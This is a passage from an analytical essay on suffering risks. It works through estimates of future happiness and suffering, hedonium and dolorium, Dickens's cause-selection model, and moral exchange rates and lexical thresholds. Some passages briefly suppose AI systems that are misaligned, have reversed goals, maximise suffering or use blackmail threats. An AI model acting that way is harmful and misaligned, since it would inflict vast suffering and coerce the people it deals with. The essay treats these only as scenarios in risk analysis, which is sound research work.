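The probability of misalignment does not appear in the formula, so people who disagree about it should still agree about whether this research helps, if they agree about the other quantities. The answer depends mostly on whether aligned AI would protect animals and digital minds, and on how bad near misses would be. In the fourth row, an aligned AI would cause more suffering than a misaligned one, so research would increase suffering even if it never led to a near miss.

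Later research might instead reduce suffering, because once AI goals are close to human values, further progress would mostly turn near misses into aligned AI. With the tree's original numbers, moving five percentage points of probability from near misses to aligned AI would reduce expected suffering by 12 units. The same line of research could therefore increase suffering at first and reduce it later, as Tomasik's curve suggests.

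Alignment could also make conflict more likely in the multipolar branch by creating compassionate AIs for others to threaten. If this raised the overall chance of conflict from 5% to 7% and lowered the chance of peace by the same amount, expected suffering would rise by 8 units. That is twice as much as the research described above would prevent even if it caused no near misses.

Some precautions would help whatever the other estimates are. Making near misses half as bad would reduce expected suffering by 12 units and would not require solving the whole alignment problem. Sotala and Gloor propose giving AIs a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if their main goal fails a safety check. They think it would be much easier to design an AI that avoids creating a terrible future than one that creates an excellent future, although blackmailers would have to be unable to exploit the backup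 goal.

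## The expected ratio of happiness to suffering

Some writers estimate the ratio of expected future happiness to expected future suffering, because whether a future is good on balance depends on both. Althaus (2018) calls this the E-ratio in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He distinguishes it from a person's N-ratio, which is how the person morally weighs happiness against suffering. Someone with an E-ratio of 1,000 expects a thousand units of happiness for every unit of suffering.

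The ratio is expected happiness divided by expected suffering, which is different from the average of the ratios in each possible future. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and the other with the reverse. Expected happiness and expected suffering are equal, so the ratio is 1. But the average of the two futures' ratios is about 500,000, because the ratio is a million in one future and almost zero in the other.

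The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks ratios of happiness to suffering are meaningless without a common scale. It uses one on which extreme happiness is about as good as extreme suffering is bad.

### A million to one

Althaus and Gloor report in the same essay that some notable effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, have privately estimated the ratio at a million to one. They agree that the ratio is above one, and plausibly well above it, but think this estimate is far too high and argue that such an extreme figure would require an enormous amount of evidence. They also suspect that wishful thinking and a general tendency to overestimate the chances of good events make people too hopeful.

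Their main objection is that the picture of the future behind the estimate might be wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a future with a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering, but gives a 1% chance to an equally large future that is split evenly between the two:

- Expected happiness is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 500,000 = 995,000.
- Expected suffering is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500,000 = about 5,001.

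The ratio is now about 200 to one. Nearly all the expected suffering comes from the unlikely future, so making the likely future even better would hardly change the ratio. The ratio would stay above 500,000 to one only if the chance of the evenly split future were less than about one in 500,000.

The result depends on how large the alternative future is and how much of it is suffering.

| What happens in the other 1% of cases | Ratio of happiness to suffering |
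|---|---|
| A future of equal size, evenly split | 200 to 1 |
| A future of equal size, all suffering | 99 to 1 |
| A future ten times as large, evenly split | 21 to 1 |
| A future a thousandth as large, evenly split | 165,000 to 1 |

This is a good argument against extreme confidence, but it applies to pessimists too. Someone who expected a million times as much suffering as happiness would end up expecting 200 times as much. An even split also isn't obviously the right alternative to consider, since people generally want happiness more than suffering. In the last row, doubt about the model makes much less difference because the alternative future contains so little happiness or suffering.

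### Hedonium and dolorium

The last row may be more realistic than it looks, because the size of a future here means the amount of happiness and suffering in it, not the number of stars or minds. A civilisation that set out to create happiness might get far more of it from one star than a civilisation that produced it by accident.

*Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a blog post by Carl Shulman, introduces names for two hypothetical kinds of computing hardware. Hedonium is arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium to produce the most pain.

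Shulman expects computers designed to produce pleasure or pain to account for most of the total happiness and suffering, if they exist. Computers could run copies of animals' nervous systems on much less energy than the originals use, and programs with only the features needed for pleasure or pain could produce even more of either with the same energy. If a civilisation used a significant share of a galaxy's resources in this way, the happiness and suffering of all its humans and animals would be negligible by comparison. Computers built for other purposes would also contribute far less.

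On this view, a hedonist, who cares only about pleasure and pain, can estimate the value of the future with a short formula:

net pleasure ≈ H × (expected energy spent on hedonium) − D × (expected energy spent on dolorium)

H is the pleasure that hedonium produces per unit of energy, and D is the pain that dolorium produces per unit of energy. If H equals D, the happiness-to-suffering ratio is the expected energy spent on hedonium divided by the expected energy spent on dolorium. Even weak benevolence could then make the future good, as long as it led to moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

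This weakens the objection to the million-to-one estimate. Suppose the likely future is full of hedonium that produces a thousand times as much welfare per unit of energy as ordinary minds do. A future that used the same energy for ordinary minds, half of them miserable, would contain only a thousandth as much happiness and suffering in total, and the ratio would stay near 165,000. The ratio would fall to 200 only if there were a 1% chance of a future in which someone used half of that energy for dolorium. It would therefore depend mostly on how likely anyone is to create dolorium on a vast scale.

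One commenter on Shulman's post doubted that there would be much hedonium or dolorium, because if many groups of settlers compete, those that spend their resources on growth will tend to displace those that spend them on pleasure. The commenter also expected hedonium and dolorium to appear in the same futures, because nobody would threaten to create dolorium unless a powerful rival cared about pleasure and pain. If blackmailers carry out threats that create 10 units of dolorium for every 1,000 units of hedonium, the ratio of hedonium to dolorium cannot exceed 100 to one, however much hedonium there is. Another commenter asked whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure, which an AI could also use to bargain.

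### Does pleasure cost as much energy as pain?

Shulman starts by assuming that H equals D. Pleasure and pain both seem to need some link to awareness, memory and decisions, so they should make similar demands on the hardware.

Human experience suggests that happiness and suffering are not symmetric. As Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* points out, most people would not accept a few minutes of torture in return for an equally long period of any pleasure they know. Shulman answers that evolution made pain the stronger signal, but an engineer could set pleasure to its maximum.

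The commenter Gwern raised an objection that does not depend on evolution. Far more arrangements of a body are deadly than healthy, so if pain corresponds to disorder and pleasure to order, pleasure should be harder to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to injury because this helped animals survive, and that an artificial mind would not need the same connection. Gwern then distinguished between minds cut off from the world and minds that know what is going on in it. If a mind wants the world to be a certain way and has accurate information, satisfying it requires changing the world. This is a good point about satisfying preferences, but it matters less for hedonium, which only has to feel good.

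Knutsson (2017) questions whether it is meaningful to compare the energy needed for a unit of pleasure with the energy needed for a unit of pain. He thinks this presents the same problem as comparing fear with pride, which would first require knowing what a unit of each was. One proposed unit is the smallest difference that a person can notice. But hardware designed to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might not seem to suffer especially badly, so it could score highly without having much of what people care about.

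Knutsson also notes that energy efficiency leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware. Even if H equals D, dolorium might be easier to invent. If a civilisation had the same budget for each substance but had to spend nine-tenths of the hedonium budget and half of the dolorium budget on research, it would make five times as much dolorium as hedonium. Over billions of years, though, a single research project would probably be a small part of the cost.

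Some philosophers deny that pleasure could be as intense as pain even in principle. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* discusses the Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If perfect contentment is the best possible state, hedonium could not improve on it.

These objections make it hard to be confident that H equals D, but even a fairly small chance that it does can keep the ratio high. In a LessWrong discussion of Daniel's talk, one participant suggested that a suffering risk could be more than a million times as bad as extinction. Another replied that there was probably more than a 25% chance that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. If there is a 25% chance that H equals D and a 75% chance that H is almost zero, then hedonium, measured in units of pain, is on average worth at least a quarter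 as much as dolorium is bad. If the expected amount of hedonium is 50 times that of dolorium, the ratio falls from 50 to about 12.

This calculation treats a unit of pain as fixed. If it fixed a unit of pleasure instead, the 75% chance that pleasure is much weaker would become a 75% chance that pain is much stronger, and the average would favour pain. The same two-envelope problem arises when comparing chickens with humans.

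### Dickens's model

*A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, which Michael Dickens posted in 2016, is one of the few published models to give numbers for these scenarios. Dickens built it as a spreadsheet to help decide where to donate, and invited readers to enter their own estimates. It covers much more than suffering risks, but the part on the far future assigns a probability to each of several scenarios and a welfare value to the beings in them.

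The table shows the main inputs, most of which Shulman quoted in a comment on the post. A wealthy human's welfare counts as 1. Emulations are digital copies of human-like minds. The values for digital scenarios are for the amount of energy one human brain uses. The listed probabilities add up to 96%. The last column is simplified by treating each digital scenario as using the same total energy.

| Scenario | Probability | Welfare value | Probability × value |
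|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation stays on Earth | 20% | 1 per wealthy human | negligible |
| Biological life fills the universe | 40% | 1 per wealthy human, 0.04 (positive or negative) per insect | negligible |
| Emulations | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Hedonium | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Dolorium | 1% | −1,000 | −10 |

Expected happiness is 50.3 and expected suffering is 10, so the ratio is about five to one. Hedonium and dolorium account for more than 99% of total expected happiness and suffering, although their combined probability is only 6%.

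Biological life barely affects the expected ratio because it uses so little energy. Dickens assumed 10^11 humans per star, whereas Newberry's figures imply that a star like the Sun could power 2 × 10^23 digital minds. Even if a star also had 10^19 insects with bad lives, their combined welfare would be only −4 × 10^17.

#### Shulman's criticisms

Shulman's comment listed many problems with the inputs. One was that hedonium's value was too low compared with that of insects. A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, while a honeybee has about a million and most insects have far fewer. If the energy for one human brain could run a million insect brains, their welfare would add up to 40,000, or 40 times the value assigned to hedonium. This contradicts the definition of hedonium as the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Dickens agreed that this was a mistake.

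Correcting the error would make little difference to the ratio. If hedonium and dolorium were both 40 times as powerful, expected happiness would be about 2,000 and expected suffering 400, which is still five to one. The correction would make the other scenarios matter even less.

Shulman also objected to the 40% chance that the model gave to a universe full of biological life. In this scenario, people settle many galaxies but leave almost all the energy unused and create no significant number of machine minds. Biological brains cope badly with cold and injury, use energy inefficiently and are hard to transport between stars. Dickens replied that nobody should be more than about 90% sure that people in the far future will not be biological. But Shulman's objection was that the model had no scenario in which biological life existed alongside far more machine life, and Dickens conceded this.

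The biological scenarios were also oddly pessimistic. The model gave a 30% chance to factory farming and a 40% chance to settlers spreading wild animals, but no chance to large numbers of happy pets, or to ecosystems redesigned to give animals more pleasure and less pain. Shulman thought that a civilisation able to settle galaxies would hardly need farms to produce food. The value of 1 assigned to emulations, equal to the welfare of a wealthy human today, also seemed too low, since emulations need never be ill, hungry or tired and could adjust their own moods. If their value were 100, expected happiness would rise to 80 and the ratio to eight to one.

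#### From a fifth to a fiftieth

The criticism with the largest effect on the ratio concerned Dickens's estimate that dolorium was a fifth as likely as hedonium. Shulman asked what a poll would find if people had to choose between creating as much suffering as possible and as much happiness as possible. Almost everyone would presumably choose happiness.

Dickens agreed that a fifth was probably too high and reduced it to a fiftieth. Dickens thought it extremely unlikely that ordinary people would decide to create dolorium, but saw some chance of a malevolent AI. The most likely causes were a reversed goal, or an AI designed for a hostile purpose, such as conquering other countries, whose goals led it to maximise suffering. Dickens called both remote possibilities.

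If hedonium keeps its 5% chance, the revision gives dolorium a 0.1% chance. Expected suffering falls from 10 to 1, and the ratio of happiness to suffering rises from five to one to about 50 to one. Net welfare rises by only 22%, from 40.3 to 49.3. The revision therefore matters little to someone who thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering, but for someone who thinks it takes ten, it changes expected net welfare from negative to positive.

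Dickens changed this guess tenfold after one exchange of comments, without new evidence, and a different critic might have argued for a twentieth or a five-hundredth. The comparison with what people want is a good reason to consider dolorium less likely than hedonium, but it cannot establish how much less likely, because the main routes to dolorium do not depend on many people wanting it.

Shulman raised another difficulty about how the probabilities of hedonium and dolorium are related. The model's version of hedonium consists of huge numbers of tiny minds, which people might not create if they did not care about such minds. Dickens expected greater concern for tiny minds to make hedonium more likely and dolorium less likely. But it might make both more likely, because people who wanted to make the world as bad as possible would do so more efficiently if they knew that tiny minds mattered.

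#### Leaving out the extremes

Some readers may find hedonium and dolorium too speculative to include. Without them, Newberry's population for digital minds and a 30% chance of emulations give 6 × 10^22 units of expected happiness per star. If the only suffering comes from 10^19 unhappy insects per star in the 40% of cases where biological life fills the universe, expected suffering is 1.6 × 10^17 units per star. The ratio of happiness to suffering is nearly 400,000 to one, not far below the private estimates that Althaus and Gloor criticised.

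But this result depends on the assumption that no emulation ever suffers. If emulations suffered 1% of the time and were happy the rest of the time, with equal intensity, the ratio would be about 99 to one. A model can easily produce an enormous ratio if it includes a vast happy population but leaves out the ways that population might suffer.

### Happiness and suffering by accident

Hedonium would result from a deliberate choice. If nobody with power cares about welfare, the ratio depends on what accidents produce. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that accidents favour suffering because human values are complex. Its example is a brain that forms by chance in empty space and feels a few seconds of intense happiness. Many people would not care much about this happiness, because it has no connection to anyone's life, but they might well care if the brain were in agony.

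Althaus similarly thinks there are probably many more distinct futures that 99.5% of people would consider extremely bad than ones that the same share would consider extremely good, and that there might be none of the extremely good ones. In *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique*, a forum discussion, one participant imagines that a third of humanity thinks pleasure without liberty is worse than meaningless, a third thinks people must earn their rewards, and a third wants pure bliss. A universe designed to suit any one group might then seem worse than extinction to the other two.

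This gives a reason to expect fewer futures that everyone likes, but the number of possible futures of a given kind doesn't determine how probable that kind is. People are more likely to aim for some futures than others, and they may easily bring about even a rare kind if they try. The argument is stronger for accidents, because nobody is aiming for them.

The main reply is that accidents can also produce happiness. Evolution was not directed at welfare, yet animals feel pleasure as well as pain, and Groff and Ng's corrected model leaves open which of the two predominates. There may be a practical reason for having both. Suppose a robot brings home 20, 22 or 25 pieces of litter, and its designer wants it to feel better the more it collects. Feelings of 0, 2 and 5 would do this, but so would −2, 0 and 3, which differ by the same amounts but have a smaller total strength. If stronger feelings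 use more energy, the arrangement that uses the least energy includes both pain and pleasure.

It is unclear whether this holds for minds in general. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik says he remains very confused about why animals feel both. He considers whether engineers could build minds that respond only to different degrees of bliss, but doubts that future robots would choose to build them out of altruism.

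If accidental pleasure and pain are roughly equal, a hedonist would put the accidental ratio of happiness to suffering at about one to one. Someone who counts all the pain but only a hundredth of the pleasure, because they think the rest is not part of a worthwhile life, would put it at about one to 100, even if they agreed with the hedonist about everything that will happen.

The same disagreement affects deliberately designed futures. Dickens originally found that animal advocacy did about twice as much good as AI safety research, but the order reversed if turning the universe into hedonium was not a good outcome. If dolorium is a fiftieth as likely as hedonium, giving hedonium no value leaves expected suffering unchanged but cuts expected happiness from 50.3 to 0.3 units per unit of suffering.

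That calculation is unfair to people with more complex values, because a civilisation that shared their values would not build hedonium. It might instead create minds with friendships, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure. If such minds produced a tenth as much value as hedonium for the same energy, and had the same 5% chance, the ratio would be about five to one.

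## Exchange rates between suffering and happiness

An estimate of the happiness-to-suffering ratio describes what the future will contain. Deciding whether that future is good also takes a moral judgment, the exchange rate. If it takes r units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering, then:

net value = expected happiness − r × expected suffering

By this calculation, a future is better than an empty universe only if its ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than r. The calculation counts only happiness and suffering, and leaves out other moral considerations such as rights or the wrongness of killing.

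Suppose that people in a settled galaxy are happy 99.9% of the time and suffer the rest of the time, about nine hours a year, and that their suffering is as intense as their happiness. Every 1,000 years of life then contain 999 units of happiness and one of suffering.

| Exchange rate | Happiness | Suffering × rate | Net value | Future is good if people suffer for less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
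| 1 | 999 | 1 | 998 | half of the time |
| 100 | 999 | 100 | 899 | 3.6 days a year |
| 10,000 | 999 | 10,000 | −9,001 | 53 minutes a year |

The future's net value is zero at an exchange rate of 999 and negative at higher rates. Raising the rate from 1 to 100 reduces the net value by only a tenth, but at a rate of 10,000 the net value is negative and nine times as large as it was at a rate of 1. A larger population would multiply all the net values without changing their signs.

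### The torture trade

One way to test a person's exchange rate is to ask whether any amount of happiness, for any number of people, could justify the worst possible torture of someone who has not agreed to it. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) imagines a torture broadcast to billions of viewers who enjoy it. If happiness can always outweigh suffering, enough enjoyment would make the torture right, a conclusion Vinding finds abhorrent. The book's "astronomical atrocity problem" is whether the happiness of a vast civilisation in space could justify the extreme suffering that would come with it.

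Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* compares settling space to Omelas, a city in an Ursula K. Le Guin story where the people's happiness depends on the misery of one child. The essay argues that this comparison is too favorable to space settlement, because the real future would probably contain far more suffering relative to its happiness than Omelas does.

People may refuse the trade for reasons unrelated to exchange rates, such as believing that torturing someone is wrong whatever good comes of it. Vinding tries to rule this out with a variant in which the torture saves a crowd from even worse torture. Many people would find that easier to accept, although the act is the same. But the beneficiaries also differ, since the crowd is in desperate need and the television audience was doing fine.

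In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord suspects that concern for the worst off explains many intuitions about suffering. He suggests testing this by asking whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who prefers to give the happiness, or even hesitates, cares at least partly about who gets the benefit.

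Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, changes the Omelas story instead. The child now lives in a distant country, and the city's happiness no longer depends on her misery, but the effort to rescue her would destroy that happiness. Mogensen no longer feels that the happiness has to be given up. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the child's suffering is far from the worst possible, and that destroying a city is a harm in itself. It argues that it would be fairer to start with an empty world and ask whether to create the city and the child together.

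### Equal weight

Classical utilitarians use a rate of 1, so if the torture amounts to a million units of suffering, they accept it in exchange for more than a million units of happiness.

The best argument against giving suffering more weight than happiness comes from the choices people make in their own lives. People exercise when it hurts and sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Ord imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, both measured by their effect on the person's own well-being. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, each of these bargains has a value of 10 − 15 = −5. Someone who used that rate would have to prevent an exchange that makes everybody better off.

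This is a strong objection to overriding people's choices about their own lives, but in the torture trade one person suffers and others benefit. Vinding cites Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", under which benefits to people who are already well off cannot make up for burdens on somebody else. This principle permits the painful exercise and forbids the torture, but taken literally, it also forbids pricking one person's finger to bring bliss to billions.

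In a large future, much of the suffering might fall on animals or digital workers while others enjoy the benefits. If so, the trade-offs people accept in their own lives are a poor guide to the right exchange rate. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* criticizes classical utilitarians from Bentham onwards for doing little to defend the premise that happiness can outweigh suffering.

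Ord gives a reason to distrust the urge to refuse the trade. People find it hard to feel any difference between a million and a billion, so when they try to imagine unlimited happiness, they probably imagine only a large amount.

### Extra weight on suffering

Someone who thinks equal weight counts happiness too much can choose a higher rate, such as 10 or 100. The philosopher Karl Popper, whom Ord quotes, wrote that "human suffering makes a direct moral appeal", and that there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. A higher rate reflects this difference but still allows great happiness to outweigh a trivial pain.

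Anyone with a finite exchange rate must accept the torture trade once it offers enough happiness. At a rate of 100, for example, 100 million units of happiness offset a million units of torture, and there is no upper limit on the happiness offered.

Ord also doubts that a rate other than 1 makes sense, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If a unit of each means an amount with equal moral importance, they count equally by definition. If it means an amount with equal effect on a person's well-being, giving suffering extra weight again forbids the bargain that everyone wants.

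Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians have the same problem, since giving suffering and happiness equal weight requires a common unit as much as giving suffering more weight does. He also distinguishes two versions of the view that suffering has more weight. On the first, suffering is worse for a person than the same amount of happiness is good for them. On the second, the two matter equally to the person, but suffering has more effect on the value of the world. Ord's bargain is a problem only for the second version. On the first, someone who turns down 10 units of pleasure because it comes with 5 units of pain is acting in their own interest. But then the disagreement with classical utilitarians is about what is good for people, not about how to weigh one person's good against another's.

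Benthamite proposes physical units of happiness and suffering in a short video on the Effective Altruism Forum. For a fixed number of particles, one unit of happiness is the happiest brain they could form, and one unit of suffering is the most miserable. This gives a rate of two to one a definite meaning. But nobody can build either brain to compare the two, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one rate to another.

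### Diminishing value of happiness

The exchange rate need not be constant. Each extra unit of happiness might add less value than the one before, and the total might approach a limit. As an invented example, let suffering count in full and let H units of happiness be worth:

1,000 × H / (H + 1,000)

However large H becomes, the total value of happiness never reaches 1,000. The first unit of happiness makes up for about one unit of suffering. When there are already 9,000 units of happiness, it takes about 100 more to make up for one unit of suffering, and when there are 99,000, it takes about 10,000 more. A person with this view can turn down the torture trade however much happiness it offers, because a million units of suffering outweigh any amount of happiness.

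For this to work, the limit has to apply to the happiness of the whole world. Knutsson describes curves of this shape for one individual's happiness at one moment, and under that kind of limit a billion extra happy people could still add a billion times as much value as one.

A limit on the total value of happiness has odd consequences. Suppose a future always contains 999 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. With one unit of suffering, the future is worth about 499, but with more than about 999 units, it is worse than nothing, even though the ratio is the same. The value of a new happy life also depends on how many other happy people there are, including any in the distant past or in other galaxies. Mogensen recalls Parfit's objection that nobody should have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. Since suffering has no limit in this example, enough headaches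 would outweigh any amount of happiness, just as enough torture would.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A lexical view gives one kind of value absolute priority over another, so the second kind only breaks ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In the strictest form, any suffering outweighs any amount of happiness. Ord imagines someone in paradise who pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and thinks the scent was worth it. On the strict view, it would be right to reduce everyone to a life of potatoes and piped music to prevent that prick.

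Most defenders therefore set a threshold, holding that only extreme suffering cannot be outweighed by happiness. They would not accept torture in exchange for any amount of happiness, so they think no ratio of happiness to suffering is high enough to make a future with such torture worth having.

Vinding defends a threshold by appealing to people in agony, some of whom find their suffering unbearable and judge, at that moment, that nothing good could outweigh it. A being in extreme bliss might judge the reverse, and they cannot both be right. Vinding thinks we should side with whoever is worst off, and doubts that such bliss exists. But extreme pain leaves little room in the mind for anything else, so a judgment made in agony is strong evidence of how bad the agony is, but weaker evidence of how it compares with goods the person cannot attend to.

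Mogensen derives the threshold view from two claims that many people accept:

1. Some number of lives of torture, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living.
2. Any number of happy lives can be outweighed by enough lives that are just barely not worth living.

If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives (claim 1), then a single tortured life is too. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, a trillion barely bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion trillion barely bad ones, which contradicts claim 1. Under claim 2, enough barely bad lives would outweigh any paradise. One tortured life is worse than all of those lives together, so it also outweighs the paradise.

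The proof assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that the value of adding a life does not depend on who else exists. A limit on the total value of happiness conflicts with the last assumption.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion and considers its apparent support for human extinction its greatest drawback. A future of any size will almost certainly contain at least one life of torture. Allowing that some populations cannot be compared does little to avoid this problem, because extinction would still be no worse than a future with enough tortured lives. If "enough" is ten billion, that is one in 10^18 of the 10^28 future people in Newberry's cautious estimate, which Mogensen cites, or one in 10^13 using the corrected figure of 10^23.

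The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that the threshold view compares extreme suffering only with happiness. Someone who holds it can also think that killing is terrible, or that humanity will eventually abolish suffering and should survive to do so. These replies avoid the conclusion that humanity should go extinct, but they defend its survival only as a way to avoid other bad things, and happiness still carries no weight when torture is at stake.

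The proof also fails if claim 2 is false. Mogensen describes a theory that gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The trivial score matters only when the deep scores are equal. A few deeply good lives could then outweigh any number of barely bad ones. The short lives of most wild animals may be only barely bad, so on this theory 10^19 unhappy arthropods might not outweigh one excellent human life.

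#### Slightly milder pains

Ord's main argument against a threshold starts with a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every pain is only finitely worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. With 100 steps, each doubling the badness, agony would be about 10^30 times as bad as a pinprick, but a large enough amount of happiness could still outweigh it.

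To keep the threshold, a defender has to accept either that one of two almost identical pains can be infinitely worse than the other, or that at some point one more pinprick makes things infinitely worse. The remaining possibility Ord allows is that happiness can add only a limited amount of value, the limit discussed above.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexicality* replies that a tiny step can still cross a boundary of this kind. A very slightly unpleasant state differs only a little from a neutral one, yet it is worse than any number of neutral states. This is true because neutral states have no value to add up. That explanation doesn't apply to two neighbouring pains near the threshold, since both are already very bad. Vinding's criterion offers a possible explanation for them, because one pain might be bearable and the next not. But the line would have to be remarkably sharp,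 since sparing one person the slightly worse pain would justify inflicting the milder one on a trillion people.

#### Small probabilities

Nobody can be certain that an action carries no risk of torture. If torture is infinitely worse than the loss of any happiness, a person would always have to choose the action with the lowest risk of torture, however small the difference. They would have to give up a paradise of 10^30 happy lives to reduce the chance of one tortured life from two in 10^30 to one in 10^30. Mogensen notes that the philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that lexical views have absurd implications under risk, but sets the objection aside because it applies equally to claim 1.

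One response is to ignore any risk below some level, such as one in a million. But suppose a civilisation takes ten million independent risks, each with a one in ten million chance of causing a life of torture. Each risk is small enough to ignore, yet the chance of at least one such life is about 63%. Judging the risks together avoids this problem, but then whether a risk counts depends on which others people choose to group with it.

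Another response is to set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. The view would then be nearly irrelevant to life on Earth, but it could matter more in a future where engineers might design minds to suffer.

### Hidden exchange rates

In *Summary*, an outline of Mogensen's paper, Southan separates the question of how much happiness and suffering there is in the world from the question of their moral weights. Knutsson doubts that the two questions can be separated. If Ann suffers and Ben, Chloe and Diana are each half as happy as she is miserable, the total seems to be −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. This sum makes sense only if feelings can be added across people like lengths, which most economists deny.

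A brain scanner would not solve the problem, because someone would first have to decide which happy brain state matches which miserable one. Counting noticeable differences would not solve it either, because a person who notices twice as many may just be better at telling pains apart.

In Knutsson's example, one person thinks the joy of a researcher who makes the discovery of a lifetime is as great as the misery of someone about to commit suicide. Another thinks only a heroin rush, or something beyond any human experience, would match that misery. Both could say they give happiness and suffering equal weight and still disagree about the value of nearly every future.

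The moral judgment can therefore be part of the units instead of the exchange rate. Suppose someone would accept one minute of torture only in return for at least a week, or 10,080 minutes, of very good life. If a minute of either counts as one unit, this person's exchange rate is about 10,000. If torture counts as 10,080 times as intense, the rate is 1. Both descriptions lead to the same decisions, but someone who used the higher intensity and the higher rate together would count the same judgment twice and require about 100 million minutes of good life for each minute of torture.

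An estimate that the future has a net value of +900 therefore has no definite meaning without both the units and the exchange rate. The Center on Long-Term Risk states its units, which treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equal. A reader who thinks extreme suffering is 100 times worse would need to apply a rate of 100 to its ratios. Knutsson asks authors to state their units or admit that they are making up numbers to express their values. He sees nothing wrong with making up numbers, since the arithmetic may lead to surprising conclusions that prompt people to reconsider.

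### Uncertainty about the rate

Many people are unsure which rate is right. Suppose someone gives 50% credence to a rate of 1, 40% to 100 and 10% to 10,000. The obvious approach is to take the average, which is about 1,040. At that rate, the future in the table, with its ratio of 999, is slightly bad, even though this person has 90% credence in rates at which it is very good.

But this average holds the value of a unit of happiness fixed, so the two-envelope problem arises again. Fixing the value of a unit of suffering instead makes a unit of happiness worth 1, 0.01 or 0.0001, with an average of about 0.504. This gives an effective rate of about 2, at which the future is very good. Because the uncertainty is about ethics, no fact determines which unit should stay fixed.

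Lexical views make the difference more extreme. If happiness is the fixed unit, even a 1% credence that nothing can outweigh torture makes the average exchange rate infinite for any future that contains torture. If suffering is the fixed unit, the same credence gives happiness a 1% chance of being worth nothing, which lowers its average value by about 1%.

Another option is to add up the credence in each verdict, which gives a 90% chance that the future in the table is good. This avoids choosing a unit, but it ignores how much is at stake. At a rate of 10,000, the future is about nine times as bad as it is good at a rate of 1. Authors can avoid the problem by publishing their units and the rate at which their verdict changes from good to bad, which is 999 here. Readers can then compare that rate with their own. Those who hold a lexical view can instead use the estimated probability and amount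 of extreme suffering.

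## Why the estimates differ by so much

An estimate of expected suffering is the product of several uncertain numbers. Changing one number at a time shows how much each contributes to the disagreement.

### Changing one input at a time

Take a future in which some of humanity's digital successors suffer. Suppose it has a 1% chance of happening and contains Newberry's 10^30 lives of 100 years each. The minds suffer 1% of the time at the reference intensity, and each has a tenth of a human's moral weight. Expected suffering is then:

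0.01 × 10^32 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^27 human-years

Apart from Newberry's population, these are arbitrary middle values. The table below replaces them one at a time with low and high figures. The populations come from "How many sentient beings the future could hold", the weights from "Sentience probabilities and moral weights", the probabilities from "Published probabilities and what each one refers to", and the shares of time from "The expected ratio of happiness to suffering".

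| Input | Baseline | Range | Expected suffering (human-years) | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, up to physical limits | 10^30 lives | 10^14 to 10^58 | 10^11 to 10^55 | 44 |
| Population, expected totals only | 10^30 lives | 10^14 to 10^30 | 10^11 to 10^27 | 16 |
| Share of time spent suffering | 1% | one in a million to 50% | 10^23 to 5 × 10^28 | 5.7 |
| Moral weight | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1,000 | 10^26 to 10^31 | 5 |
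| Probability | 1% | 0.025% to 70% | 2.5 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^28 | 3.4 |

The moral weights range from that of a mind with a human's capacity for welfare but only a 1% chance of feeling anything, to that of a mind that certainly feels and has a thousand times a human's capacity. The lowest share of time spent suffering corresponds to the private estimates of a million units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and the highest corresponds to equal amounts of each.

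Population size contributes by far the most to the differences between estimates, even without Bostrom's 10^58 and Newberry's largest scenarios, which describe how many beings could exist rather than how many to expect. Probability contributes the least, although it is the number people usually ask for. One reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 1% can increase the total at most a hundredfold. The range of probability estimates also overstates the disagreement, because it mixes answers to different questions. On whether suffering will outweigh happiness if humans settle space, Stafforini's and Tomasik's answers differ only by a factor of about 50.

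### Size and sign

Expected suffering cannot be negative, so these changes affect only its size. Net welfare can change sign, but population, the input that matters most for size, cannot change the sign here. A larger population multiplies happiness and suffering equally, as does a higher probability for this one future or a higher moral weight for every mind in it.

The share of time spent suffering and the exchange rate do affect the sign of net welfare. If the minds are happy whenever they aren't suffering, net welfare reaches zero at an exchange rate of almost a million for the lowest share in the table and 1 for the highest.

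Moral weights can also change the sign of an estimate when a future contains both happy and unhappy groups, as they did when Brauner and Grosse-Holz switched from neuron counts to their square roots. Changing the probabilities has a similar effect when it shifts the balance between good and bad futures.

Even people who agree on every input may disagree about how to combine them. Anthis's scores for arguments about human expansion average about −0.3 (a total of −7), which looks close to a tie. With the doubling method, the same scores average −410, which looks like a decisive case against expansion.

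### Multiplying uncertain numbers

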